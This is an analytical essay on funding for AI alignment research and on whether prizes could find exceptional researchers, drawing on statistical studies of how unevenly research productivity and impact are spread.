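# How unevenly research ability is spread among alignment researchers, and what prizes can do to find talent

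## The case for a prize and what it assumes

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including when people cannot check the systems' work directly. It is one branch of AI safety, which also covers security, policy and tests for dangerous capabilities. Some people in AI safety think progress on alignment depends on a few exceptional researchers, and that a large prize open to anyone could find more of them and bring a breakthrough within months or a few years. Others expect progress to come from many contributors. Still others doubt that anyone can yet state the problem as a contest question, or that judges would recognise a winning answer.

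The hardest part of the problem is overseeing work that people cannot check. Developers can train a model by having people rate its answers, but this helps only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Some alignment researchers therefore look for ways to supervise models on tasks that are too hard for any rater. Others study the computations inside a model. Still others build what Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes as "model organisms", toy settings in which they provoke misbehaviour in a real model and see which remedies work. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies.

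### Who does the work and who pays for it

Counts of alignment researchers differ because people draw the boundary in different places. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, looked only for people working directly on systems far more capable than humans. They found only the Alignment Research Center (which pursues a theoretical programme), parts of Google DeepMind, scattered individuals, and probably Sequent, a newly announced organisation. A commenter objected that much research on current models is alignment work too, and put the number of people doing it at "a few hundred". The definition above includes work on current models, so the commenter's figure is the one that fits it, though it is an informed guess.

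A count of company staff gives a similar order of magnitude. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026) published an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The count includes people who work on security and on protecting users, so it is too high for alignment alone. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said it was too low, and none offered a better figure.

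AI companies pay these employees well. Anthropic has advertised salaries of $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment researchers and engineers, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). Outside the companies, most of the money is philanthropic, and the largest giver by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security, and training and recruiting people for the field. The foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

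Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a smaller grantmaker, lists that sum alongside those of other funders. Its 2025 total for Coefficient Giving differs from the foundation's own figure because it adds up the publicly listed grants from two of the foundation's funds, $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from its global catastrophic risks fund.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
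| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |

With the seven smaller funders on Manifund's list, the totals come to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another. Even so, the totals have roughly tripled in a year. Staffing has not kept up, and Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by its grantmakers' time. This helps explain why some people now want a way to spend money without a funder having to judge every applicant beforehand.

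### Paying in advance and paying on results

Grants and salaries pay for research in advance. The funder judges a person or a plan and bears the loss if nothing comes of it. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, works this way. It had more than £27 million to give in February 2026, when it made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). A project typically receives between £50,000 and £1 million (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026).

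Paying researchers in advance can work well. In August 2023, four people who give out money through Manifund put $143,000 into starting a research group called Timaeus. The group later merged into Resolution, an alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, to which Coefficient Giving has since granted $160 million. Manifund (2026) reports this in a fundraising appeal, which is likely to feature successes, so the example shows that early grants can find good groups but not how often they do.

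Prizes pay for results and come in two kinds. An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for whoever meets a stated goal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn, has one open now, listed on Manifund as $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies. A retroactive prize rewards work already done, without a goal set in advance. Harms gave out $27,000 in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September for existing papers on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off (*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, 2026). Harms chose the winners alone.

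The difference between the two kinds of prize shrinks if a retroactive prize is awarded every year, because researchers can then expect it and work towards it. Harms wants prizes to be "regular, predictable, and large" enough for people to aim at. Such a prize gives researchers a reason to do good work without anyone having to specify that work beforehand, but it cannot direct them to a particular problem.

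### The argument for prizes

*AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026), a forum post from July 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the case. It starts from the idea that prizes suit problems when nobody can predict who will solve them. If everyone knew who would solve a problem, it would make sense to fund that person now.

Applicants also know things about themselves that funders do not. A mathematician may have good reason to trust a half-formed idea but no way to prove its worth on an application form, where people with worse ideas will sound just as confident. A prize lets her act on what she knows, without the funder having to estimate her chance of winning. Suppose she puts that chance at *q*, the prize is worth *V*, and trying would cost her *c* in time and lost salary. If she does not mind risk, she should enter when *qV* is greater than *c*. With a prize of $10 million and a cost of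 $400,000, about a year's pay at the salaries Anthropic advertises, she should enter if she thinks her chance is better than 4 per cent.

The third attraction is that the funder pays only for success. If nobody wins, the funder keeps the prize money and loses only the cost of running the contest. But OscarD notes that a winner might have done the work even without the prize.

The same arithmetic limits how much effort prize money can buy. If only one entrant can win, the entrants' chances add up to at most 100 per cent, so no more than 25 people can each have a chance of 4 per cent or better. If those 25 people spend $400,000 each, they spend $10 million in total, which is the value of the prize. To get more effort than that from a single award, the organiser needs entrants who overrate their chances or who want something besides the money. OscarD relies on the second kind of entrant and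 puts much weight on publicity, because a prize with enough prestige draws more work than its cash value would justify.

A prize also lets a funder pay later, which is better than paying now if the funder's investments are growing fast. OscarD thinks this delay could easily more than double what the money buys. Later judges might also have capable AI systems to help them assess entries, whereas a grantmaker has to use scarce expert time today.

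OscarD concedes that prizes have several drawbacks. Contestants will exploit any flaw in the winning conditions. They also have reason to hide early results from one another, so different teams waste effort on the same intermediate steps. Smaller awards for partial results can help if the organiser makes publication a condition. Some able people cannot afford to work for a year on the chance of being paid, or will not take the risk. For them, OscarD would combine the prize with some upfront funding.

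Prizes work best when judges can verify a solution easily, as with a mathematical proof, which is far quicker to check than to find. In the post's most serious concession, OscarD is pessimistic that anyone can specify a solution to the alignment problem, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. OscarD is more hopeful about hardware for verifying how companies use their computers, because engineers can say what the device must do. Prizes for alignment would have to rely on human judgement instead. One option is a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable when a diverse panel of AI safety researchers agrees with high certainty that somebody has solved the problem. But OscarD expects many incremental improvements before then, and so does not think that one big prize at the end is the best design. Prizes for the best paper of the year would reward those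 improvements, but the judging would be subjective and take a good deal of time.

A commenter named Austin replied three days later with a different reason to run contests, which was that prizes are "great at surfacing talent". On this view, a contest can succeed even if no entry solves anything, as long as the organisers meet somebody they would otherwise have missed. He cited an essay competition that the forecasting company Manifold ran with the newsletter ChinaTalk, which he believed ended up hiring the winner as an editor. He also thought that people overrate how much the size of the prize matters. In his view, some modest book-review contests had turned up good writers, while much richer essay prizes had disappointed him. He put more weight on the organisers' efforts to seek out entrants and give them quick feedback. These are one person's impressions of writing contests, where the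 entry is a direct sample of the skill being judged.

### Five premises

The claim that a large open prize could find exceptional people, who could then make a breakthrough in alignment, combines both purposes. It rests on five premises.

1. **Ability is very uneven.** Research ability has a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. This has to hold for ex-ante performance, what one could have expected of a person beforehand on the evidence then available. Ex-post performance, what the person turned out to achieve, includes luck, and nobody can recruit the lucky in advance.
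2. **Progress depends on the top of the distribution.** A hundred competent researchers cannot replace one exceptional one. This does not follow from uneven ability, because a field might have a few stars and still advance mainly by adding up many ordinary contributions.
3. **People of top ability now outside the field would do well in it.** Proposals to recruit the mathematician Terence Tao take this for granted. Coefficient Giving has already put money on something close to it, with an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.
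4. **Judges could recognise their work.** This is a matter of verifiability, meaning how cheaply and reliably someone who did not produce a solution can check it.
5. **The problem is tractable within the prize period.** Tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort raises the chance that a problem is solved. Here the effort that a prize attracts would have to make a solution appreciably more likely within months or a few years.

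The argument also relies on an unstated assumption from the general case for prizes, which is that funders find it hard to identify people of top ability. A funder who wants Fields medallists can look up their names and contact them directly. A prize has an advantage over direct contact only for people whose promise does not show in their record, or whose interest in alignment nobody has guessed.

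A talent search, which uses a contest, a programme or an offer to identify people who will do good research later, needs much less than the whole list of premises. Ability has to be uneven (1), or it would hardly matter whom the search found. If the search looks beyond the field, outsiders have to do well once they enter it (3). The fourth premise has to hold only in a weak form: judges must be able to rank entries well enough for the ranking to help predict the quality of later work, but they don't have to know what a full solution would look like. The problem does not have to be tractable within the prize period. Progress does not strictly have to depend on the top few researchers either, since someone who does ten times the usual amount of useful work is worth finding even where progress is a sum of many contributions. The winners do have to stay and work on alignment afterwards, and prize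 money does not oblige them to.

For a prize to produce a breakthrough by attracting exceptional newcomers, all five assumptions must hold. The fourth must hold in a strong form, because the judges must be able to tell a real solution from a persuasive one that fails. A prize might also produce a breakthrough by drawing so many entrants that one of them gets lucky. This would not require ability to be very uneven or progress to depend on the top few researchers, but it would still require a tractable problem and judges who can identify the right answer. Proposals for very large alignment prizes, which go back at least to 2022, mostly aim for a breakthrough.

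The larger claim is a good deal less likely to be true because it depends on more premises. If each premise independently had a 70 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about 17 per cent of the time, and the three that an outward-looking talent search needs would hold about 34 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent figure is only for illustration, and the premises are not really independent. For example, judges who can state exactly what a solution must do have probably also made the problem easier to solve.

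## Measuring how uneven research ability is

The argument for a prize assumes that research ability is very uneven. Most of the evidence comes from counts of papers and citations, which depend on luck as well as ability. Suppose two equally able researchers, Ana and Ben, finish their doctorates in the same month and choose problems that look equally promising. They work equally hard and publish three papers each. Ana's problem turns out to be fruitful and hundreds of people build on her papers, but Ben's leads nowhere and hardly anyone cites him.

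Ana and Ben have the same ability, meaning what a person brings to one project and would bring to the next. They also have the same output, if output means the amount of work they complete. Their impact, meaning the effect of their work on other people's work, differs greatly, but only because of luck. They had the same ex-ante performance despite very different ex-post performance. An employer hiring for a new project should have no preference between them, even though Ana's record looks much better.

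The case is harder to judge if Ana saw something in her problem that Ben would have missed. Her success is then partly due to research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments to pursue. Taste is part of ability, and an employer should pay for it. But a single success looks the same whether taste or luck produced it. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation only if Ana keeps picking fruitful problems, so measuring ability requires several works by each person.

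### The lognormal distribution and the top share

A convenient measure of unevenness is the top share, the fraction of a group's total output that comes from its most productive *p* per cent. If everyone produced the same amount, the top 1 per cent would produce 1 per cent of the total.

People who study scientific careers often describe output and impact with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation of the logarithm multiplies output or impact by a fixed ratio, rather than adding a fixed amount as in an ordinary bell curve. The ratio depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Someone one standard deviation above the median produces 1.6 times as much as the median person if σ is 0.5, and 2.7 times as much if σ is 1.

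The top share depends only on σ:

share of the top *p* = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*) − σ)

Here Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a proportion *p* of the curve lies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so a person has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the middle to be in the top 1 per cent. The formula then subtracts σ to convert from a share of people to a share of output. If someone picks a unit of output at random, each person's chance of having produced it is proportional to how much they produce. For a lognormal distribution, weighting people in this way moves the bell curve to the right by exactly σ standard deviations and leaves its shape unchanged. With σ = 1, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the middle of the shifted curve, and 9 per cent of output lies beyond it.

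| σ | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% | Person at the 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 3.4% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 39% | 9.2% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 20% | 33 |

### Why skills that multiply produce skewed output

Adding up many independent influences tends to produce a bell curve. Multiplying them tends to produce a lognormal distribution, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

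The physicist William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, applied this idea to research in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far larger difference than in simpler acts such as running a mile. He argued that this is because a researcher has to do several different things well to publish a paper. He listed eight, including thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop, and writing adequately. If the chance of publishing a paper is the product of all eight, someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each will publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸).

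So output can be extremely skewed even though no single skill is. How skewed depends on how correlated the skills are. Suppose each of the eight has a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.2, so that someone one standard deviation above the median is 22 per cent better than it. If the skills are independent, most people are good at some and poor at others. The product of the eight then has σ = 0.2 × √8, or 0.57, and the top 1 per cent of people produce about 4 per cent of the papers. If the skills are perfectly correlated, σ is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, and the top 1 per cent produce 23 per cent.

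The multiplied factors in Shockley's argument could be circumstances, such as a good supervisor, a well-equipped laboratory and time free from teaching, rather than mental abilities. Shockley leaned towards a mental explanation, though. He later took up eugenics, and an ecologist who admires the paper thinks the roots of those views are already visible in it (*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*). Shockley's data also only count papers, so they cannot show whether the people who published most did the most valuable work.

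### Separating the person from the luck

Citations come closer to measuring impact, and a long career includes enough papers to separate a person's usual standard from luck. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) began with 236,884 physicists who had published in the Physical Review journals between 1893 and 2010. They kept the 2,887 who had published for at least twenty years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received in the first ten years after publication.

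They first found that each physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of papers that physicist published. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published. The chemist John Fenn won his for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

This randomness might suggest that success is all luck. Sinatra and colleagues tested that idea with a model in which every paper by every physicist draws its impact from one common pool, so that physicists differ only in how many draws they get. The model failed. It could not reproduce how the best paper's citations rose with the number of papers a physicist wrote, and it did not explain why the biggest hits went to people whose other papers also did well. The researchers therefore added a personal factor, *Q*:

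impact of a paper = *Q* × *p*

Each physicist has one *Q* for a whole career. The luck factor *p* takes a new value for each paper, from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49, and the first published highly cited papers throughout. According to the model, someone with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations. Someone with a *Q* of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get 250 citations.

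Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *Q* + log *p*, and the variance of each part shows how much it matters. The estimated variances were 0.21 for log *Q* and 0.93 for log *p*, with no correlation between the two parts. For a single paper, the author therefore accounts for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or 18 per cent, of the variation in log impact, and luck accounts for the rest. Luck evens out over many papers, because the variance of an average of *n* independent draws is 0.93/*n*. The author accounts for 53 per cent of the variation in the average over five papers, and 82 per cent over twenty. An evaluator can therefore judge an author's usual standard much better from a list of twenty papers and their citations than from reading one paper.

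The variance of log *Q* is 0.21, so its σ is 0.46. With this σ, the formula gives the top 1 per cent of physicists about 3 per cent of total *Q*, and the physicist at the 99th percentile has a *Q* 2.9 times the median. This is much less concentrated than talk of a few exceptional people might suggest. But *Q* measures impact per paper, and some physicists also write many more papers than others. The variance of the log number of papers is 0.33, and its covariance with log *Q* is 0.09. The variance of log expected career impact is therefore 0.21 + 0.33 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.72, which gives a σ of 0.85 and a top-1-per-cent share of 7 per cent.

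The two measures give very different estimates of how many stars there are. With a σ of 0.85, about one physicist in 300 has ten times the median's expected career impact. With a σ of 0.46, only about one in four million has ten times the median *Q*, though a sample of 2,887 careers is too small to confirm a figure that far out in the tail. A recruiter who wants a steady stream of good papers should care about both quality and quantity, but one who wants a single breakthrough has more reason to look at *Q*. In the model, doubling the number of papers adds only seven citations to the best paper of someone with a *Q* of 1.2, compared with more than 50 for someone with a *Q* of 10.

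The sample leaves out people who failed early and quit, which probably makes *Q* look more even than it is among everyone who tries research. The authors also checked six other disciplines, from biology to economics, and reported that their findings held there. In *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra applied the same model to films, songs and books as well as scientific papers. They again found that any work in a career was equally likely to be the biggest hit, and that a single hit was not enough to give someone a high *Q*.

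A later model, presented by Liu and colleagues in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), drops the assumption that *Q* stays constant and lets it rise for a time, then fall back. This explains why a person's best works tend to come close together, even though the streak occurs at a random point in the career. Streaks also make talent harder to spot, because the early papers a recruiter reads may predate the streak.

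### Research compared with other work

Daniel and Todd (2021) compare the physicists with people in other occupations in *How much does performance differ between people?*, which they call a shallow literature review. They report that the top 1 per cent account for about 4 per cent to over 80 per cent of the total in fields with heavy-tailed results, against 3 to 3.7 per cent in simple jobs.

| Measure and group | Share of the top 1%, according to Daniel and Todd |
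| --- | --- |
| Founders' equity, companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator | over 80% |
| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, authors with at least six | 46% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, scientists with roughly above-average citations there | 26% |
| Income, worldwide in 2005 | 21% |
| Career citations, physicists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Career papers, physicists with long careers | 4.0% |
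| Output in jobs of medium complexity, such as cook | 3.7% |
| Output in jobs of low complexity, such as mail carrier | 3.0% |

The figures for physicists come from the model of Sinatra and colleagues, and the 7.2 per cent agrees with the calculation above. Some of the other rows cover groups already selected for success. Very few authors spend six weeks on the bestseller list, so that row is weak evidence of how unequal novelists are in general. Even within science, the choice of group can change the answer greatly, as the gap between the 26 per cent and the 7.2 per cent suggests.

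The figures for cooks and mail carriers look about twice as high as they should be. They rest on a meta-analysis from 1990, which Daniel and Todd summarise with a bell curve for each kind of job. The standard deviation of output is 0.318 of the mean for jobs like cook and 0.193 for jobs like mail carrier. On any bell curve, the top 1 per cent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The top 1 per cent of cooks would therefore produce 1 + 2.67 × 0.318, or 1.85, times the average, which is 1.85 per cent of the total. The same calculation for mail carriers gives 1.5 per cent. Another table in the review supports the lower figures, since it puts a cook at the 99th percentile at 1.7 times the median. Daniel and Todd warned that they had not checked their spreadsheets thoroughly.

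The correction matters because the share for *Q*, the personal factor in physics, is 3.1 per cent. That makes *Q* roughly twice as concentrated as output among cooks and mail carriers by the corrected figures, but no more concentrated by the published ones. *Q* is closest to output in complex jobs such as physician or attorney. The meta-analysis put the standard deviation of output in those jobs at 0.475 of the mean, and the ratio for *Q* is 0.48. The match is rough, because the jobs data describe applicants and the physics data describe people who lasted twenty years.

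Most of the table concerns ex-post performance, and skewed results do not show that ex-ante performance is skewed too. A lottery has very skewed results, although every ticket is worth the same before the draw. Daniel and Todd conclude that ex-ante performance is heavy-tailed in at least one relevant field, science, because past citations predict later citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict success in mathematics. Their best guess is that it is often heavy-tailed in other complex work whose results can range over many orders of magnitude. They call this debatable, and say the review made them a little less confident that very heavy tails are widespread.

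A commenter on the review with a background in finance objected to the term "heavy-tailed". Mathematicians apply it to any distribution whose extreme values thin out more slowly than those of an exponential distribution, and every lognormal distribution meets that test however small its σ. In ordinary use, it means that a few people produce most of the value. The commenter simulated a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.1 and found that the top 1 per cent held 1.28 per cent of the total, barely more than if everyone were equal. Multiplying two bell-shaped factors, each spread out like IQ scores, gave the top 1 per cent a share of only 1.6 per cent. So an argument that research ability must be heavy-tailed because it is the product of several skills establishes almost nothing about how much a recruiter gains from finding the best person. The size of σ has to come from data. Daniel and Todd agree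 on the practical point and advise readers to ask how heavy a tail is instead of whether it is heavy.

### Could success itself explain the skew?

A persistent gap between two people's citations might come from something other than ability. The sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect, in which success flows disproportionately to people who are already successful. Later writers call the general process cumulative advantage. Suppose Ana and Ben remain equally able, but Ana's lucky first paper gets her a better job, stronger students and readers who look out for her next paper. Her later papers may then do better than Ben's year after year, and a model with a stable personal factor would give her a high *Q*.

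Sinatra and colleagues concede part of this, writing that nobody knows how much *Q* depends on education, institution, gender or the size of a research community, and that their mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected these factors.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each, in a model where talent plays no part. Citations at first fall on papers at random. After that, most new citations are copied from earlier ones, and a citation is more likely to be copied if the cited author already has many. If citations were independent of the author, the chance that at least one scientist would have three of the 25 most-cited papers would be about 0.2 per cent. This happened in more than half of the simulations. The simulated spread of average impact also looked much like the real one.

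Simkin and a colleague had earlier traced identical misprints through reference lists and estimated that about 80 per cent of citations are copied from other papers' lists. Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated one of the curves for their luck-only model. With the corrected curve, *Q* still fits the data better, but by much less.

The simulation shows that cumulative advantage could produce the pattern. To measure how strong the effect is, we need to compare people who were equally good before one of them succeeded. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) did this with grant applicants who scored just above or just below the funding line. Narrow winners later received more than twice as much funding as narrow losers, according to Ibrahim and Zaki's (2026) summary in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*. The two groups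 should differ very little in ability, so most of the gap must come from winning. But funding is an input to research, so the funding gap does not measure the resulting gap in good work.

Ibrahim and Zaki tried to measure both influences at once in open-source software. They measured the impact of each piece of a programmer's work by counting how many other packages came to depend on it, then compared works close together in a career with works far apart. A lasting personal factor should make even distant works similar in impact, whereas a temporary boost from an earlier success should fade and make only neighbouring works similar. Their main analysis of about 14,000 careers attributed 25 per cent of the variance in impact to the lasting factor, not far from the 18 per cent that the physics model gives for a single paper.

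They were much less sure why one success tends to follow another. In the main analysis, the lasting factor explained only about a fifth of this persistence, and fading momentum explained the rest. Some of that momentum seems to have come from a gap in the data between 2020 and 2022, which they had filled by interpolation. When they left those years out, the lasting factor's share rose to 35 per cent in one half of the sample and 100 per cent in the other. They also avoid calling the lasting factor "ability", because it includes a programmer's visibility and position on the platform.

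People who believe that researchers really differ in ability can reply that past records predict future success. Sinatra and colleagues estimated *Q* from physicists' first 20 papers and used it to predict their later h-index, the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The actual h-index fell within two standard deviations of the most likely value for 71 per cent of scientists. Ranking physicists by *Q* also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and ranking them by number of papers did worst.

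This reply is weak on its own, because cumulative advantage predicts the same thing. If fame brings citations, a physicist with many early citations will have many later ones too, and fame may also help them win a Nobel Prize. Comparing papers from before and after a hit gives better evidence. If success strongly increased later success, papers published after a physicist's most-cited paper should be cited more than those published before it. Sinatra and colleagues found no discernible difference between the two. Simkin's simulation cannot address this finding, because all its scientists publish all their papers at the start. The finding does not rule out advantages a person has from the beginning, such as a famous supervisor.

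Mathematics olympiads measure ability before a research career starts, when there are no citations to accumulate. Agarwal and Gaulé (2018), whose results Daniel and Todd report, followed contestants into adulthood. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics publications and 4.5 per cent more citations. Because a high score might help someone get into a better university, they also compared people who had competed in the same year and taken their doctorates at the same university, and found the relationship was almost as strong. It also held at the very top, where an olympiad gold medallist was about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics programmes.

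Cumulative advantage in citations cannot explain a score earned at school, so at least part of the lasting difference between mathematicians must come from the people themselves. However, the scores predict only moderate differences on average. Compounding 4.5 per cent over all 42 points means that a perfect scorer can be expected to receive about six times as many citations as someone who scored zero. Citations are also a poor guide to achievement in mathematics. Simkin found only 22 of 60 Fields medallists on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was also missing.

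## What is known about the spread among alignment researchers

Nobody seems to have measured how much ability varies among alignment researchers. The field has no counterpart to the physics study by Sinatra and colleagues. There appears to be no published analysis of how unevenly citations or co-authorships are spread among alignment researchers, and no survey in which they rank one another. Anthropic has asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, but a language model wrote the proposals, so the scores can't be used to rank researchers.

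Such a study would be difficult. The physicists had all published for at least twenty years, and few people have worked on alignment for that long. Alignment researchers also publish much of their work on forums or keep it inside their companies, where citation counts miss it. And the field is small. If it has 400 people, the top 1 per cent is four people, and one lucky paper could considerably change their share of the total.

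### An estimate from AI companies

The closest thing to a measurement of this spread is an assumption in a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to predict when AI systems will take over AI research and how quickly they will improve after that. It uses a number for research taste, which includes skill at learning from the results of experiments. The model multiplies taste by the rate at which a company can run experiments, so a company with twice the taste makes twice as much progress from the same experiments.

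The forecasters assume that taste has a lognormal distribution among the researchers at an AI company, and that someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.70 times as much of it as the median researcher. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so:

σ = ln(3.70) / 3.1 = 0.42

With this σ, the top-share formula gives the top 1 per cent of researchers just under 3 per cent of the total, and the top 10 per cent about 20 per cent. A researcher at the 99th percentile has 2.7 times the median taste. These figures are close to those for *Q*, the personal factor in physics, which has a σ of 0.46. The agreement could be a coincidence, because taste concerns the value of an experiment and *Q* concerns the citations to a paper.

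The estimate draws on a survey of 12 people, whose answers compare the best researcher with the median researcher and with someone at the 90th percentile. With a σ of 0.42, each step of one standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The respondents described a smooth spread of taste, without a separate group at the top, which would have made the steps there bigger. The typical step between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times the typical step between the median and the top, assuming that the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 times assuming the best of 100.

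An earlier survey shows more clearly what people have to imagine when they answer such questions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everybody is as good as the company's best person and one where everybody is as good as its median person. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. They attribute a factor of 3.25 to better selection of experiments, which leaves about 1.9 for everything else.

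If the best person is at the 99.9th percentile, a ratio of 6.25 corresponds to a σ of 0.59, and the top 1 per cent would supply about 4 per cent of the total. However, the question was about the speed of a whole company. Even a company full of brilliant people would have to wait for its computers to run experiments, so individuals could differ by more than the difference in company speed suggests.

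### Why the true spread could be wider

Researchers need other skills besides taste, and the survey of eight suggests that these add to the spread. As with Shockley's eight skills, how much they add depends on how correlated they are. If a second skill is as uneven as taste and multiplies with it, the top 1 per cent of researchers supply about 4 per cent of the total when the two skills are independent, and about 5.5 per cent when their correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is −0.5, the second skill doesn't add to the spread, because people who are strong in one skill tend to be weak in the other.

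The survey respondents were also all thinking about people an AI company had already hired. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that companies try to select above some cutoff, which could distort the distribution. Suppose, for example, that taste among a company's applicants is lognormal and the company hires exactly the top 10 per cent by taste. The median employee is then at the applicants' 95th percentile, and an employee at the company's 99.9th percentile is at the applicants' 99.99th. They are 2.07 standard deviations apart on the applicants' scale, instead of the 3.1 there would be without selection. For the higher employee to have 3.70 times the taste of the median one, σ among the applicants must be 0.63, which gives the top 1 per cent of applicants 4.5 per cent of the total taste.

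If the company instead hires only the top 1 per cent of applicants, σ among those hired is 0.77, and the top 1 per cent of them supply 6 per cent of the total. No real company selects this accurately, so the true correction is probably smaller. The correction still matters for a prize open to anyone, because the entrants will vary more than an AI company's staff.

The forecast also treats a company's taste as the average over its researchers, which probably gives too little weight to the best people, who often decide what everyone else works on. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own guesses support this. They thought that raising everyone in a real company to the level of its best person would make research 2.5 times as fast, and that raising everyone in an all-median company to that same level would make it 6.25 times as fast. This implies that the real company already works 2.5 times as fast as the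 all-median one. If each person contributed in proportion to ability, a σ of 0.59 would make it only 1.2 times as fast, so their guesses imply that the best people contribute far more than a proportional share.

All these numbers come from people's opinions. The AI Futures Project warns that only some values in its model are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The respondents may have overstated the differences in ability, since colleagues see who succeeded and can easily mistake a lucky choice of experiment for good taste. The surveys also covered people who work at AI companies, most of whom try to make AI systems more capable and often learn quickly whether an idea has worked. An alignment researcher may wait years to find out, so taste can matter more but is also harder to acquire and recognise.

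### The belief in a small top group

Many people in AI safety believe the spread is far wider than this, and that a handful of researchers produce most of the field's insights. If ability is lognormal, σ would have to be about 2.3 for the top 1 per cent to produce half of the total, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile would be about 1,300 times as productive as the median one. Even for the top 10 per cent to produce half, σ would have to be about 1.3, and that researcher would be about 50 times as productive as the median, compared with the four to six times that people in the surveys had in mind.

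The two views differ less if "insights" means only the rare outstanding ones. Suppose that an idea's value is its author's taste multiplied by luck, that taste has a σ of 0.42, and that luck varies as much as Sinatra and colleagues found for physics papers. If everyone has the same number of ideas, the top 1 per cent of people by taste will produce about 14 per cent of the best one in a thousand ideas. That is five times their share of the total value of all ideas, but everyone else still produces most of the outstanding ones.

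Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, has described how he came to believe that impact is heavy-tailed. He used to think that the early rationalists, members of an online community devoted to clear reasoning, had been lucky to judge AI progress better than most academics, and that Peter Thiel and Elon Musk kept getting lucky too. He now thinks that people can be good enough to keep succeeding, and that he resisted this idea for psychological reasons. As a result, he has lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people in the hope that something comes of it, and tries to reach the very best ones instead. He also finds that the best thinkers in AI safety are still disproportionately those who joined very early.

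Ngo is right that repeated success is evidence of ability, but his examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Investors and entrepreneurs benefit from cumulative advantage, since one success brings them money and contacts for the next attempt. The early rationalists' judgement about AI may count as only one success, however many of them shared it, because they read and persuaded one another.

Another participant in the discussion gave his university college as an example of how such beliefs spread. About a dozen people who attended it between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time on AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. The college is unlikely to have admitted that many gifted forecasters by chance. Friends probably persuaded each other, in which case joining early is better evidence of whom someone knew than of how well they think.

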